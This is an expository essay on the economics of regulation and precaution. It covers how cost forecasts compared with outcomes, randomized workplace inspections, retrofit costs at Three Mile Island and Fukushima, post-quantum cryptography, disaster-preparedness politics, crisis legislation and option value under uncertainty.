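A forecast can be right on average and still be too high most of the time. Suppose a rule has an 80% chance of costing $50 million and a 20% chance of costing $300 million. The expected cost is $100 million, so an agency that forecasts this amount will overestimate in four cases out of five. Simpson (2011), in *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?*, gives several reasons to expect regulatory costs to follow this pattern, with many moderate outcomes and a few very expensive ones.

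Averaging the ratio of forecast to actual cost is also misleading, because it can make unbiased forecasts look too high. In an example from Simpson, a rule will cost either 50 or 150, with equal probability, and the agency correctly forecasts an average of 100. The forecast is then either twice the actual cost or two thirds of it, so the average ratio is 1.33.

Simpson, an economist at EPA, proposed a different test. If forecasts are unbiased, a line fitted through actual and forecast costs should start at zero and have a slope of one. For 18 rules, the fitted line was

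actual cost = −0.092 + 0.948 × forecast cost

Chance could readily explain the difference from an unbiased forecast. But the slope could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 0.77 to 1.13, so the test could easily miss a bias of 10% or 20%. Only one of the 18 rules came from the EPA, and eight were Dutch. The individual errors are more striking, with forecasts ranging from a fifth of the actual cost to eleven times as much.

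Later reviews also found large errors in cost forecasts, with no consistent direction. *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation* (Morgenstern, 2018) reports that forecasts were too high for six of eight federal rules and too low for two. Five of those six were efficiency standards for household appliances, so they are hardly independent cases. For one of the two underestimates, a renewable fuel rule, the price of biofuel credits in 2013 implied that the rule was costing up to 15 times what EPA had predicted. Agencies had also overestimated the benefits in 10 of 18 comparisons.

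In *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (2021), Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton examined 28 studies of 13 EPA rules. (Kopits and Wolverton work for EPA.) They found that EPA had probably overestimated unit costs for four rules and underestimated them for at least two, but had too little evidence to identify a general tendency. For ten of the 13 rules, firms complied differently than EPA had expected. Carmakers, for example, changed their paint instead of installing expensive equipment to capture the fumes.

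In the best-known example of an exaggerated forecast, industry predicted that cutting sulphur dioxide emissions to reduce acid rain would cost as much as $1,500 a ton, but permits later sold for about $150. Part of the difference came from railway deregulation, which was unrelated to the rule and made low-sulphur coal cheaper. The EPA's forecast of total spending was about right for the first years of the programme.

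An analyst would therefore do better to check whether a rule would still be worthwhile if it cost several times more or less than expected, instead of cutting every official forecast by a fixed percentage.

### Vinyl chloride, from forecast to outcome

On 22 January 1974, the chemical company B. F. Goodrich told federal health officials that several workers at its plastics factory in Louisville, Kentucky, had died of angiosarcoma, a rare liver cancer. The workers had been breathing vinyl chloride, the gas used to make PVC. Four people at the factory had died of the cancer within five years, while the whole country had only about 21 such deaths a year, according to Page and Munsing's *Occupational Health and the Federal Government*.

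That October, OSHA cut the legal limit for vinyl chloride in workplace air from 500 parts per million to 1, averaged over an eight-hour shift. Manufacturers said this was impossible, and OSHA's own consultant agreed. The consultant put the cost at about $1 billion, including new equipment, lost production capacity and higher running costs.

The industry complied within 18 months and spent $228 million to $278 million, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995), a study for Congress. Firms sealed leaks, improved ventilation and automated some of the work, mostly as the experts had foreseen. They also adopted a process that nobody had predicted, which came on the market within a year of the rule. It reduced workers' exposure and improved PVC production. Production capacity fell only modestly.

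The same study covered seven other OSHA rules. The table shows the easiest cases to compare, with amounts in the dollars of each case's period.

| Rule | Forecast | Actual spending | Main reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinyl chloride, 1974 | About $1 billion in total | $228–278 million | Compliance was easier than expected, and a new process helped |
| Cotton dust in textile mills, 1978 | $280 million a year | $83 million a year | Mills were replacing old machines anyway |
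| Lead in smelters, 1978 | $150 million for equipment | At most $20 million | Few smelters installed all the required equipment |
| Ethylene oxide in hospitals, 1984 | $24 million a year | Slightly more | Many hospitals went well below the legal limit |
| Formaldehyde in foundries, 1987 | $11 million a year | $6 million a year | Most foundries switched to safer resins |

The lead rule looks like the greatest success by total spending alone because smelters saved money by giving workers respirators and protective clothing instead of cleaning the air. More than a decade later, the air in most smelters still contained over four times the legal limit of lead. The vinyl chloride rule was a real bargain because firms met the limit for about a quarter of the forecast cost.

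Serious lung disease fell from 20% of textile workers to about 1% after the cotton dust rule, but foreign competition was also pushing mills to buy modern machines, which made less dust. Some of the improvement would therefore have come without the rule, and an analyst should leave that part out of both the rule's costs and its benefits.

### What inspections add

Regulators can inspect firms that ignore a rule, but inspections also cost money. California's safety agency chose some workplaces for inspection at random, which allowed researchers to measure the effect of inspections. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen.

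Injury rates fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. Both estimates are imprecise, with 95% ranges of 2% to 18% and 8% to 51%. The researchers found no evidence that inspections reduced employment, sales, credit ratings or firms' chances of survival. Levine (2012) told Congress that they had found no effect on wages either. A study of this size could miss a small loss of jobs, but its results are strong evidence against claims that inspections seriously damage businesses.

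The same team later studied a much larger federal programme, which used a lottery to choose which of 13,251 especially dangerous workplaces to inspect. Over four years, being chosen led to 3% fewer injuries that kept people off work, according to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the foundation that funded the study. The result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). Some workplaces that lost the lottery also had inspections later, which probably hid part of the effect.

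Each OSHA inspection prevented about 0.8 injuries and cost the agency about $3,400, or about $4,250 per injury prevented. An injury serious enough to keep someone off work can easily cost more than that in medical care and lost wages. This comparison leaves out what employers spent on fixing the hazards, so it doesn't prove that the programme pays for itself, but that spending would have to be large to reverse the result.

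### Building safety in or adding it later

The textile mills complied cheaply because they added dust control while replacing their machines. Adding a safety feature to something already built or in use, called retrofitting, usually costs more than including it in a new design, because workers have to fit it around existing equipment and the plant may have to close while they do.

Suppose a feature costs K in a new plant and c times as much as a retrofit t years later. If q is the chance that the plant will turn out to need it, and r is the discount rate, building it in from the start is cheaper when

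q > (1 + r)^t / c

If a retrofit costs five times as much as including a feature at the start, and the need would appear after ten years, then at a discount rate of 4% including it at the start is cheaper on average only when the chance of needing it is above about 30%. If a retrofit costs twice as much, the chance must be above 74%. A high retrofit cost is therefore a weak argument for including every feature that might one day be useful.

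The calculation changes if people discover the need through an accident. Suppose the feature costs $1 million in a new plant and $5 million as a retrofit, and the accident costs $50 million. Building the feature in then saves the owner $55 million ten years later, and the threshold falls from 30% to about 2.7%. Most of the benefit of acting early comes from avoiding the accident.

### Changes at nuclear plants after Three Mile Island

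On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped from the reactor. A light in the control room showed that the valve had received the signal to close, but not whether it had closed. The operators thought the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply. About half of the core melted. Little radiation escaped, but the cleanup took more than a decade and cost about $1 billion.

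The same type of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in September 1977, and operators there had made the same mistake, but the reactor was running at low power and was not damaged. An engineer at the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, then urged the company to send clearer instructions to plants with similar reactors, which would have cost almost nothing. The presidential commission on the accident found that the company had not sent them before March 1979.

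After the accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered many changes at every American plant. Some were fairly cheap, such as an indicator showing the valve's true position, better training and a technical adviser on every shift. Others required utilities to redesign control rooms, build emergency centres or install equipment for sampling radioactive water after an accident. Radiation limits how long people can work in parts of a reactor building, and a closed plant earns nothing. If replacement electricity costs $500,000 a day, a retrofit that closes a plant for 30 days costs $15 million in replacement electricity alone.

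Plants that were still under construction had to change too. In *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016), Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus found that American reactors completed after the accident typically cost more than twice as much per unit of capacity as earlier ones, even without counting interest. The accident explains only part of this increase. Costs had been rising since the late 1960s, and a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama had already led to demands for stricter fire protection. Slower growth in electricity demand also gave utilities less reason to finish quickly.

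Some features of a plant, such as its location or, at Fukushima, its height above the sea, are almost impossible to change after it is built. In 1980 the NRC began to require workable plans for evacuating the area around each plant. Construction of the Shoreham plant on Long Island was already well under way. In 1983 the county government concluded that nobody could evacuate the area safely and refused to take part in a plan. The utility finished the plant at a cost of more than $5 billion, but it never entered commercial service. If the rule had existed when the utility was choosing a site, it could have chosen another location or decided not to build.

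The NRC later limited its own power to order retrofits. Since 1985 it has generally had to show that a change would make a plant substantially safer and that the benefit justifies the cost, unless the plant needs the change to provide adequate protection. A feature that prevents $5 million of expected harm would be worth including in a new reactor for $2 million but not worth adding to an old one for $10 million. Old plants can reasonably remain less safe than new ones under this test, so the rules in force when a plant is built matter more.

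### Does it cost more to fix software late?

Software engineers have long believed that the same logic applies to their work. TechWell's *What Does It Really Cost to Fix a Software Defect?* (2013) traces the idea to Barry Boehm, who argued in 1976 that a fault costs more to fix the later someone finds it. Later versions of the claim often put the cost of a fix after delivery at 100 times the cost during early planning. This is plausible because programmers may build a lot of code on a mistaken requirement and then have to rewrite it all.

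O'Reilly's *Does the Cost of Fixing Software Increase over the Project Life Cycle?* quotes the programmer Kent Beck, who argued that if the cost of changes rises only slowly, developers should make each decision as late as possible and build only what they need now. If it rises steeply, they should settle the design early.

*Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) examined 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014 and found no evidence that faults consistently took much more effort to fix when developers left them until a later stage. Menzies and colleagues believed it was the largest study of the question, and it is strong evidence against a universal rule that late fixes take many times more effort.

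The study is weaker evidence about the most serious faults. Developers on these projects followed a method that has them review their work early and record the time they spend on each fault, so they may have caught the worst problems before they spread. The study also measured the effort of fixing a fault but not the harm to users before it was fixed. A programmer may need an hour to correct a security flaw whether it is a day old or five years old, but thieves may have used the older flaw to steal millions of records.

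Some retrofits cost little. A company can send a corrected program to a million phones, whereas a utility has to rebuild each control room separately. But even a software change can be slow and expensive if the faulty part is built into many other systems.

### The switch to post-quantum cryptography

Banks, websites and governments use public-key cryptography to protect messages and confirm identities. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could break its most common forms. Although no such computer existed, the US standards agency, NIST, asked researchers in 2016 to propose replacements. It published the first three "post-quantum" standards in August 2024, and the US government aimed to complete most of its own switch by 2035.

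Starting decades before the danger arrives can be reasonable, because spies can copy encrypted messages now and read them once they have the means. The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed the problem as a simple inequality. If messages must stay secret for x years, the switch takes y years, and someone will be able to break the old system in z years, then some secrets will leak when

x + y > z

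If medical records must stay private for 15 years and a hospital needs 10 years to switch systems, it has to start switching 25 years before the old system fails.

In July 2024, the White House estimated that the switch would cost federal agencies about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035, or roughly $650 million a year. This rough estimate excluded national security systems and the private sector. Part of the cost was for replacing equipment that cannot run the new methods. As with the textile mills, an agency can save money by switching when it would be buying new equipment anyway, but only if it has enough time.

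The benefit of starting early depends on how much a rushed switch would cost. At a discount rate of 4%, postponing $7.1 billion of work by a year saves about $280 million. If rushing would double the bill, postponing costs more than it saves, on average, when it raises the chance of a rush by more than four percentage points, or two points if rushing would triple the bill. Any harm from stolen secrets would lower both thresholds.

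On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency urged operators of the country's most sensitive networks to speed up their switch at once. Three days later, in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, the two AI companies announced that their unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods, and they described the weaknesses as no immediate threat to the public. Both brought their own switch forward to the first half of 2027.

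According to the companies, the weaknesses do not affect the new American standards. Ten years of work prompted by quantum computers had therefore produced a replacement in time for a different threat. Britain's influenza plans were poorly suited to COVID-19, but a new cryptographic method can protect against any attack that works only on the old one. Organisations that had already listed where they use the old methods, or bought equipment that can run the new ones, had less to do urgently. The White House estimate assumed a switch lasting until 2035, so it is a poor guide to the cost of a faster one.

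Moving early also carries a risk, because the replacement can fail too. In 2022 researchers broke SIKE, a cryptographic method that NIST was still considering, in about an hour on an ordinary computer. An organisation that had built SIKE permanently into its devices would have had to replace the devices. Engineers can reduce this risk by designing systems whose cryptographic method can be changed through a software update. This adds to the initial cost but makes the next retrofit much cheaper.

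## Why governments act after disasters, and what that costs

The US government began replacing vulnerable cryptography before anyone had broken it, but it spends most of its money for natural disasters after they happen. From 1985 to 2010, federal agencies spent about thirty times as much on disaster relief as on preparedness (Bechtel and Mannino, 2021, *Ready When the Big One Comes?*). The evidence suggests that preparedness works well but that voters don't reward it.

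### What voters reward

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Healy and Malhotra compared federal spending in 3,141 American counties with presidential election results from 1988 to 2004. They followed each county over time and allowed for nationwide swings. Where disaster relief rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained almost 0.8 percentage points of the vote. Preparedness spending, such as flood protection and earthquake planning, had no detectable effect on votes.

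They also estimated how much damage preparedness prevents. Raising preparedness spending by 1% over two election cycles cut damage in the next cycle by 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle and preparedness spending $670 million, so

damage avoided per dollar = (0.105 × $47 billion) / $0.67 billion = $7.37

This covers a single four-year cycle. Including later years brings the total to about $15, assuming a 4% discount rate and projects that lose 6% of their effect each year.

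The return is high because the spending was tiny compared with the damage. Even if preparedness were only a seventh as effective as estimated, it would have paid for itself within four years. The estimate avoids the selection bias of case studies because it includes counties where no disaster struck. But it averages over projects that officials chose to fund, presumably the most urgent ones, so additional spending would probably achieve less per dollar.

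Voters ignored preparedness spending even when a project was large or when one president started and finished it. They rewarded relief only when it went directly to individuals, such as farmers who had lost crops, and not when it paid for clearing debris. Since 99.6% of preparedness money went to shared projects, a preference for personal payments could explain much of why voters rewarded relief but not preparedness. The data contain too few preparedness payments to individuals to test this.

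Voters may not be as short-sighted as these results suggest. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a summary of research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, argues that legislators underestimate public support for preparedness. Bechtel and Mannino surveyed 2,618 Americans and found that people who had lived through a disaster were no more supportive of preparedness than others, but that information about its costs and benefits raised support. In one question, they described a dam that would prevent $20 million of flood damage and varied its price from $2 million to $14 million. Outside a survey, few voters see such figures before an election.

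### Who pays and who benefits

Suppose a safety rule would cost ten companies $10 million a year each and save 100 million people an average of $3 a year. The benefits would be three times the costs. Each company would have good reason to spend a few million dollars fighting the rule, but hardly anyone would spend an evening defending the rule to save $3. The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups with much at stake often defeat large groups whose members each have little at stake.

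When prevention succeeds, the people it protected also don't know that they benefited. A company can point to the factory it had to close, but workers never find out that a better valve saved them from an explosion. A disaster changes this for a while, because the victims and their families know they were harmed and can organise.

### The warnings at Fukushima

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) would have had to pay for better defences at its Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, but people across the region shared the danger. The regulator was a weak check on the company. It lacked independence from the industry and from the government agencies that promoted nuclear power, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Why Fukushima Was Preventable* (2012).

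The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant's licence assumed a tsunami of at most 3.1 metres. TEPCO put the seawater pumps 4 metres above sea level and the main buildings at 10 metres. In 2002 it raised its estimate of the highest tsunami to 5.7 metres, well above the pumps, but the regulator never reviewed the analysis. Also in 2002, according to TEPCO, a government research body warned that an earthquake of about magnitude 8.2 could happen anywhere along the ocean trench off that coast.

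In a training programme that ended in March 2006, TEPCO staff found that a 13.5-metre tsunami would knock out power at the Fukushima plant. They estimated that keeping water out of reactor 5 would cost 2 billion yen, and that a barrier around reactors 5 and 6 against a 20-metre tsunami would cost 8 billion yen (about $100 million), as Nishikawa (2012) reported in *TEPCO found wanting after knowing full well the tsunami danger*. TEPCO never formally approved the study. In 2008 it calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres. A company document described defences against a higher tsunami as "indispensable", according to *Document shows TEPCO recognized risk of huge tsunami at Fukushima plant*.

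TEPCO reported the 2008 results to the regulator on 7 March 2011, and at about that time promised to review the risk (Kageyama 2012, *Japan planned review of tsunami risk, but too late*). Four days later an earthquake cut all six outside power lines. A tsunami about 13 metres high then destroyed the seawater pumps and left only one of twelve emergency generators working, and reactors 1, 2 and 3 melted down.

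The Carnegie Endowment's "Why Fukushima Was Preventable" argues that TEPCO could have prevented a major accident by moving the backup power to higher ground or into watertight bunkers, and by protecting the pumps. European operators had strengthened their plants in similar ways after the Blayais plant in France flooded in 1999.

By a rough calculation, defending the plant could have been worth more than four times its price. The 8 billion yen barrier would not have covered the three reactors that melted down, so this calculation assumes that defending the whole plant would have cost five times as much, or 40 billion yen. In 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four former executives to pay 13.32 trillion yen for the damage (Fortune, 2022). Evidence of past tsunamis suggested that a very large one hit the region about once every thousand years, so the expected loss was about 13 billion yen a year. Over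 the twenty years the plant is assumed to have had left to run, that loss has a present value of about 180 billion yen at a discount rate of 4%. Defences that worked would therefore have been worth buying even for a manager who thought the warning had only a one in four chance of being right.

TEPCO answered that the 2008 figure came from a trial calculation "without reasonable wave source models", according to Nuclear Engineering International's *TEPCO rebuts media reports about 2008 tsunami predictions*. No large tsunami was known to have started off Fukushima, so the company had based the calculation on the source of an 1896 tsunami further north. Experts disagreed about whether that was realistic. That uncertainty was a fair reason to hesitate before building a huge sea wall, but a weaker one for leaving the generators unprotected. In 2022, the court found that TEPCO could have made the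 main buildings and equipment watertight in about two years, according to The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022). Workers had already sealed rooms in some parts of the plant.

In June 2025 the Tokyo High Court overturned the award. It ruled that the executives could not have foreseen such a large tsunami, although a parliamentary commission had called the accident a "manmade disaster" in 2012 (JURIST, *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling*, 2025). The judges did not consider the forecasts "pressing data" that demanded immediate action (MarketBeat, *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster*, 2025). The shareholders who had sued said they would appeal. A forecast can justify a cheap precaution even if it is too uncertain to make managers personally liable for ignoring it.

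### The shutdown after the accident

Japan took too few precautions before the accident and probably too many afterwards. By May 2012 none of its reactors was running, and nearly all of them stayed shut for years. Power companies burned imported gas, coal and oil instead, which cost about 3.1 trillion yen extra a year from 2011 to 2014. The four-year total was 12.4 trillion yen, almost as much as the court's figure for the accident.

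*The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021) examines how the resulting rise in electricity prices affected people's health. Between January 2011 and December 2014, prices rose by 38% in the Tokyo region, which had relied heavily on nuclear power, but by only 15% in Chugoku, which had used little. The researchers combined these differences with monthly death records and hourly temperatures from 21 large cities. A 10% price increase cut households' electricity use by about 3%. Cold weather also killed more people when electricity was expensive, probably because households used less heating.

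"Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle" estimates that higher electricity prices after the Fukushima accident caused 1,280 deaths in 21 Japanese cities over four years. These cities have 28% of Japan's population, so the same rate nationwide would mean more than 4,500 deaths. For comparison, the paper cites 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and a projection of 130 deaths from radiation.

*Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, the 2019 draft of the paper, made much stronger claims. It said in its abstract that the decision to stop nuclear production had "contributed to more deaths than the accident itself", and suggested in its conclusion that precaution had done "more harm than good". The 2021 version has a more neutral title and drops the claim about harm and good. It reports in its abstract only that higher prices increased deaths in very cold weather, but still says in the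 main text that the deaths from higher prices outnumber those from the accident.

That comparison depends on extending the results to the rest of Japan, because 1,280 deaths is slightly below the accident's toll of about 1,360. It also treats the whole price rise as an effect of the shutdown. Okinawa had no nuclear power, yet prices there rose by 14%, partly because oil was expensive. If prices would have risen by 14% everywhere without the shutdown, then the shutdown caused only about half to two thirds of the increase in the most affected regions. The national estimate then falls to between 2,300 and 3,000 deaths, which is still more than the accident caused.

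Other effects could raise the death toll. Neidell and colleagues do not count deaths from the extra air pollution. The government also urged people to save electricity. *Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) found that these campaigns increased deaths, particularly on extremely hot days, because people used less air conditioning.

Whether the shutdown was a mistake depends on how the harm it caused compares with the harm from accidents it might have prevented, not with the harm from the 2011 accident, which had already happened. A Carnegie Endowment paper put the historical rate at one major release of radiation for every 7,500 years of reactor operation. For 50 reactors over four years, that is a chance of about 2.7%. If each accident cost 13.3 trillion yen and killed 1,360 people, the shutdown prevented an expected loss of about 0.36 trillion yen and 36 lives. Had Japanese reactors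 been ten times as dangerous as the world average, the expected loss prevented would have been 3.6 trillion yen and 360 lives, still far less than the harm the shutdown caused. An accident close to Tokyo could have been much worse than Fukushima, which was a good reason to close the most exposed plants while engineers checked them, but not to keep nearly all of Japan's reactors shut for years.

Officials can count the people who died in an evacuation, but nobody can identify which people died because electricity was expensive. The deaths from the shutdown therefore put little pressure on the government to end it.

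### Are laws written in a crisis badly designed?

Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, argues that Congress legislates badly after financial crises because it has to act before anyone understands what went wrong. Her main example in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005) is that act, which Congress passed in July 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Among other things, it stopped auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and required fully independent audit committees. Romano reviewed the existing research and found little evidence that such measures improved audits or company performance. Supporters of the measures had been promoting them for years and used the crisis to get them passed.

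The law also cost more than officials had forecast. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, expected the section on internal financial controls to cost companies an average of about $91,000 a year each, excluding auditors' fees. A survey of 217 mostly large companies found an average first-year cost of $4.36 million, including those fees. Costs later fell. In *SOX after Ten Years* (2014), John Coates and Suraj Srinivasan found signs that financial reporting had improved but could not establish that the law was the cause.

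John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, replied to Romano and other critics in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012). He argues that in calm times the financial industry can block almost any serious reform, because investors are too scattered to organise against it, so reformers' only chance comes with a crisis. If he is right, it is a mistake to compare a crisis law with a better one Congress might have written at leisure, because without the crisis Congress would usually have passed no law.

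The history of two US laws supports Coffee on this point. Members of Congress made about 150 proposals for deposit insurance in the half-century before 1933, but Congress adopted it only after thousands of banks had failed. Congress had also failed for more than a decade to agree on a law about liability for oil spills when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989. It passed one the next year, which also required new tankers to have double hulls.

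Both arguments involve old proposals, so the quality of those proposals matters. Deposit insurance largely ended runs by small savers but also created moral hazard. The oil-spill law addressed a weakness that the accident had exposed, the single hull of the *Exxon Valdez*. Romano's objection is more convincing when supporters use a crisis to promote a favourite measure that would not have prevented it.

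*Policy Shock* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017) collects ten case studies of how the United States, Europe and Japan responded to oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises. The responses range from cosmetic changes that hide inaction to stricter standards and reorganised agencies. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout, for example, the American government split up an agency that had both regulated offshore drilling and collected revenue from it. The same event can also lead to opposite policies. After Fukushima, Germany closed eight reactors immediately and its last ones in 2023, while France kept its reactors and bought more emergency equipment. Both governments had learned the same facts about tsunamis and backup power, so their policies differed mostly because of their earlier politics.

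The case studies cannot show how often a crisis leads to new rules, because the editors chose cases in which rules had typically followed. In the concluding chapter, *Recalibrating risk*, they point out that Hurricane Katrina and American mass shootings arguably brought no significant regulatory change. They also note that Congress created the programme of tradable pollution permits against acid rain in 1990 without a sudden crisis beforehand.

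### How protection weakens again

Support for precautions fades when nothing happens. In late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 30% of residents named repairing the levees and pumps as one of the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters named flood protection as their top concern. The difference between the questions exaggerates the drop but probably doesn't explain all of it. Support had also faded after an earlier flood, caused by Hurricane Betsy in 1965. The federal government began improving the levees after Betsy and planned to finish in 1978, but it postponed completion to 1991 and then to 2008, so the work was unfinished when Katrina struck in 2005.

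Financial rules go through a similar cycle. After the 2008 crisis, Congress required stricter supervision of banks with more than $50 billion in assets. In 2018 it raised the general threshold to $250 billion, which let Silicon Valley Bank avoid some of the strictest rules as it grew. After the bank failed in 2023, regulators proposed higher capital requirements for large banks, and in March 2026 they proposed lower ones. Coffee calls this pattern a "regulatory sine curve". Industry keeps lobbying after the public has lost interest, so rules tend to weaken during booms, when banks are taking the most risk.

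Some loosening is sensible, because rules written in a panic can be too strict. In 2010 Congress exempted small companies from the most expensive part of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. In 2023 Japan changed its law to let some reactors run for more than sixty years. By then, the cost of new safety measures at its nuclear plants had passed 6 trillion yen. Regulators need a way to remove rules that cost too much while keeping those that seem unnecessary only because they work.

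Balleisen and colleagues recommend permanent agencies of expert investigators, such as the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. The board can criticise the airline regulator because it does not write the rules itself. Its staff keep their expertise between disasters, whereas a temporary commission starts from nothing and then disbands. Permanent investigators can also study near misses, such as the stuck valve at another nuclear plant eighteen months before the Three Mile Island accident.

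Politicians can still ignore accident investigators' findings. In February 2009 an airliner crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing 50 people. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed the captain's incorrect response to a stall warning. Six months after the board's report, Congress passed a law that raised the experience required of most new airline co-pilots from 250 flying hours to 1,500, although both pilots in the crash had flown more than 2,000.

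Romano proposes that crisis laws should expire after several years unless Congress renews them, since by then people will know more about what works. Coffee objects that an industry would only have to block the renewal, which is much easier than repealing a law. Experience with terrorism insurance supports Romano's proposal. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress agreed to share insurers' losses from future attacks for three years. It renewed the programme four times between 2005 and 2019 and gradually moved more of the cost to insurers. But insurers and property owners wanted that programme to continue. A safety rule that an industry dislikes would have few defenders, so it is safer to schedule a review but keep the rule in force unless the regulator decides to change it. European nuclear regulators similarly reassess each reactor about every ten years. A review can also tighten a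 rule when new evidence appears, like the evidence about Fukushima that emerged in 2002 and 2008.

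## When waiting to learn is worth more than acting

Regulators who review a rule every ten years expect to know more by then. The same expectation can be a reason to delay a precaution, since research may show that it is unnecessary. The break-even formula leaves out the value of keeping this choice open, which is called option value.

### A precaution that could wait a year

Suppose a factory chemical has a 40% chance of being toxic. If it is toxic, it will do $50 million of damage this year and $400 million in later years. Filters would prevent all of this damage, but they cost $100 million, which the government can't recover. A study will show within a year whether the chemical is toxic.

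Without discounting, buying the filters now costs $100 million. Never buying them has an expected cost of 0.4 × $450 million = $180 million, so the filters pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. But a government that waits for the study pays nothing if the chemical is harmless. If it is toxic, the cost is $50 million in damage and $100 million for the filters. The expected cost of waiting is therefore 0.4 × $150 million = $60 million, which is $40 million less than the cost of buying now.

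The answer changes if this year's damage would be $200 million instead of $50 million. Waiting then costs 0.4 × $300 million = $120 million, and the government should buy the filters at once. If q is the chance that the harm is real, D the damage done during the wait and K the cost of the precaution, waiting is cheaper when

q × D < (1 − q) × K

The left side is the expected damage during the wait, and the right side is the expected saving from not buying an unnecessary precaution. In the example, the expected saving is $60 million, and the expected damage is $20 million in the first version and $80 million in the second.

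A study is worth waiting for only if it could change the decision. Suppose it would detect a toxic chemical only half the time. If it found nothing, the chance of toxicity would fall from 40% to 25%, and the expected later damage would still be $100 million, as much as the filters cost. The government would gain nothing by skipping them, so it should buy them at the start and avoid this year's damage.

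### Irreversible harm and irreversible spending

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) introduced this kind of option value for decisions about developing wild land. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) restates the model with two periods. Suppose mining a valley would earn $10 million this year. After that, the mine has an 80% chance of being worth $100 million and a 20% chance of causing a net loss of $100 million, and nobody can restore the valley. Mining now has an expected value of $10 million + $80 million − $20 million = $70 million. Waiting a year and mining only if the news is good is worth $80 million. If the first year's earnings were $30 million, mining now would be worth $90 million, making it the better choice even though it is irreversible.

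Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a similar problem, a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. Planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are not averse to risk.

Spending can be irreversible too. A power company that installs equipment to clean its smoke can't recover the cost if the smoke turns out to be harmless. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, concludes that such an investment should go ahead only when delay would cost more than the expected value of the information gained by waiting. The value of waiting can be large enough that, in simulations by McDonald and Siegel in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, it was sometimes best to wait until a project's benefits were twice its cost.

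Irreversible spending is therefore a reason to wait, while irreversible harm is a reason to act. In the filter example, the government would do slightly better to act now if it could resell unneeded filters for $70 million. The expected cost of acting now would be $100 million − 0.6 × $70 million = $58 million, compared with $60 million for waiting.

### The precautionary principle

Governments agreed in the UN's 1992 Rio Declaration that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. This is a well-known version of the precautionary principle. In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) asked when the prospect of better science is itself a reason to take more precautions now.

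In their model, people consume a product that may prove toxic, and the harm depends on how much they have consumed in total. The prospect of better information has two opposite effects on how much they consume now. People expect to make better choices later, so they worry less and consume more. But their later exposure will depend on what scientists discover, which makes the future less predictable and gives cautious people a reason to consume less.

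Which effect is stronger depends on how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. Economists measure this with a number γ. At γ = 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar, and at γ = 2 it cuts that value to a quarter. Consuming less now is best when "prudence", which measures how strongly people save against uncertainty, is more than twice their aversion to risk. If c is consumption, this means

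(γ + 1) / c > 2γ / c, or γ < 1

In a simulation with γ = 0.5, better information cut the best level of early consumption from 10 units to 4, or to less than 2 if people could not remove the accumulated substance. With γ = 2, better information raised early consumption when people could remove the substance. Estimates of γ range from 0.1 to 100, so it is unclear from the theory whether expecting better science should make people more cautious. Even when γ is above 1, precautions may be worthwhile if the harm is likely or severe enough.

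Gollier and Treich (2020) add in *Precautionary principle* that a dislike of unknown odds can support the principle. They warn that interest groups can exploit a lack of evidence, for instance to block foreign competitors.

### The Collingridge dilemma

With a new technology, the cost of a precaution may rise while people wait to learn. Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, called this the "dilemma of control". *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes his summary: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time people see the need, change has become slow and expensive. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, this is partly because a widely used technology has supporters who benefit from it and resist controls.

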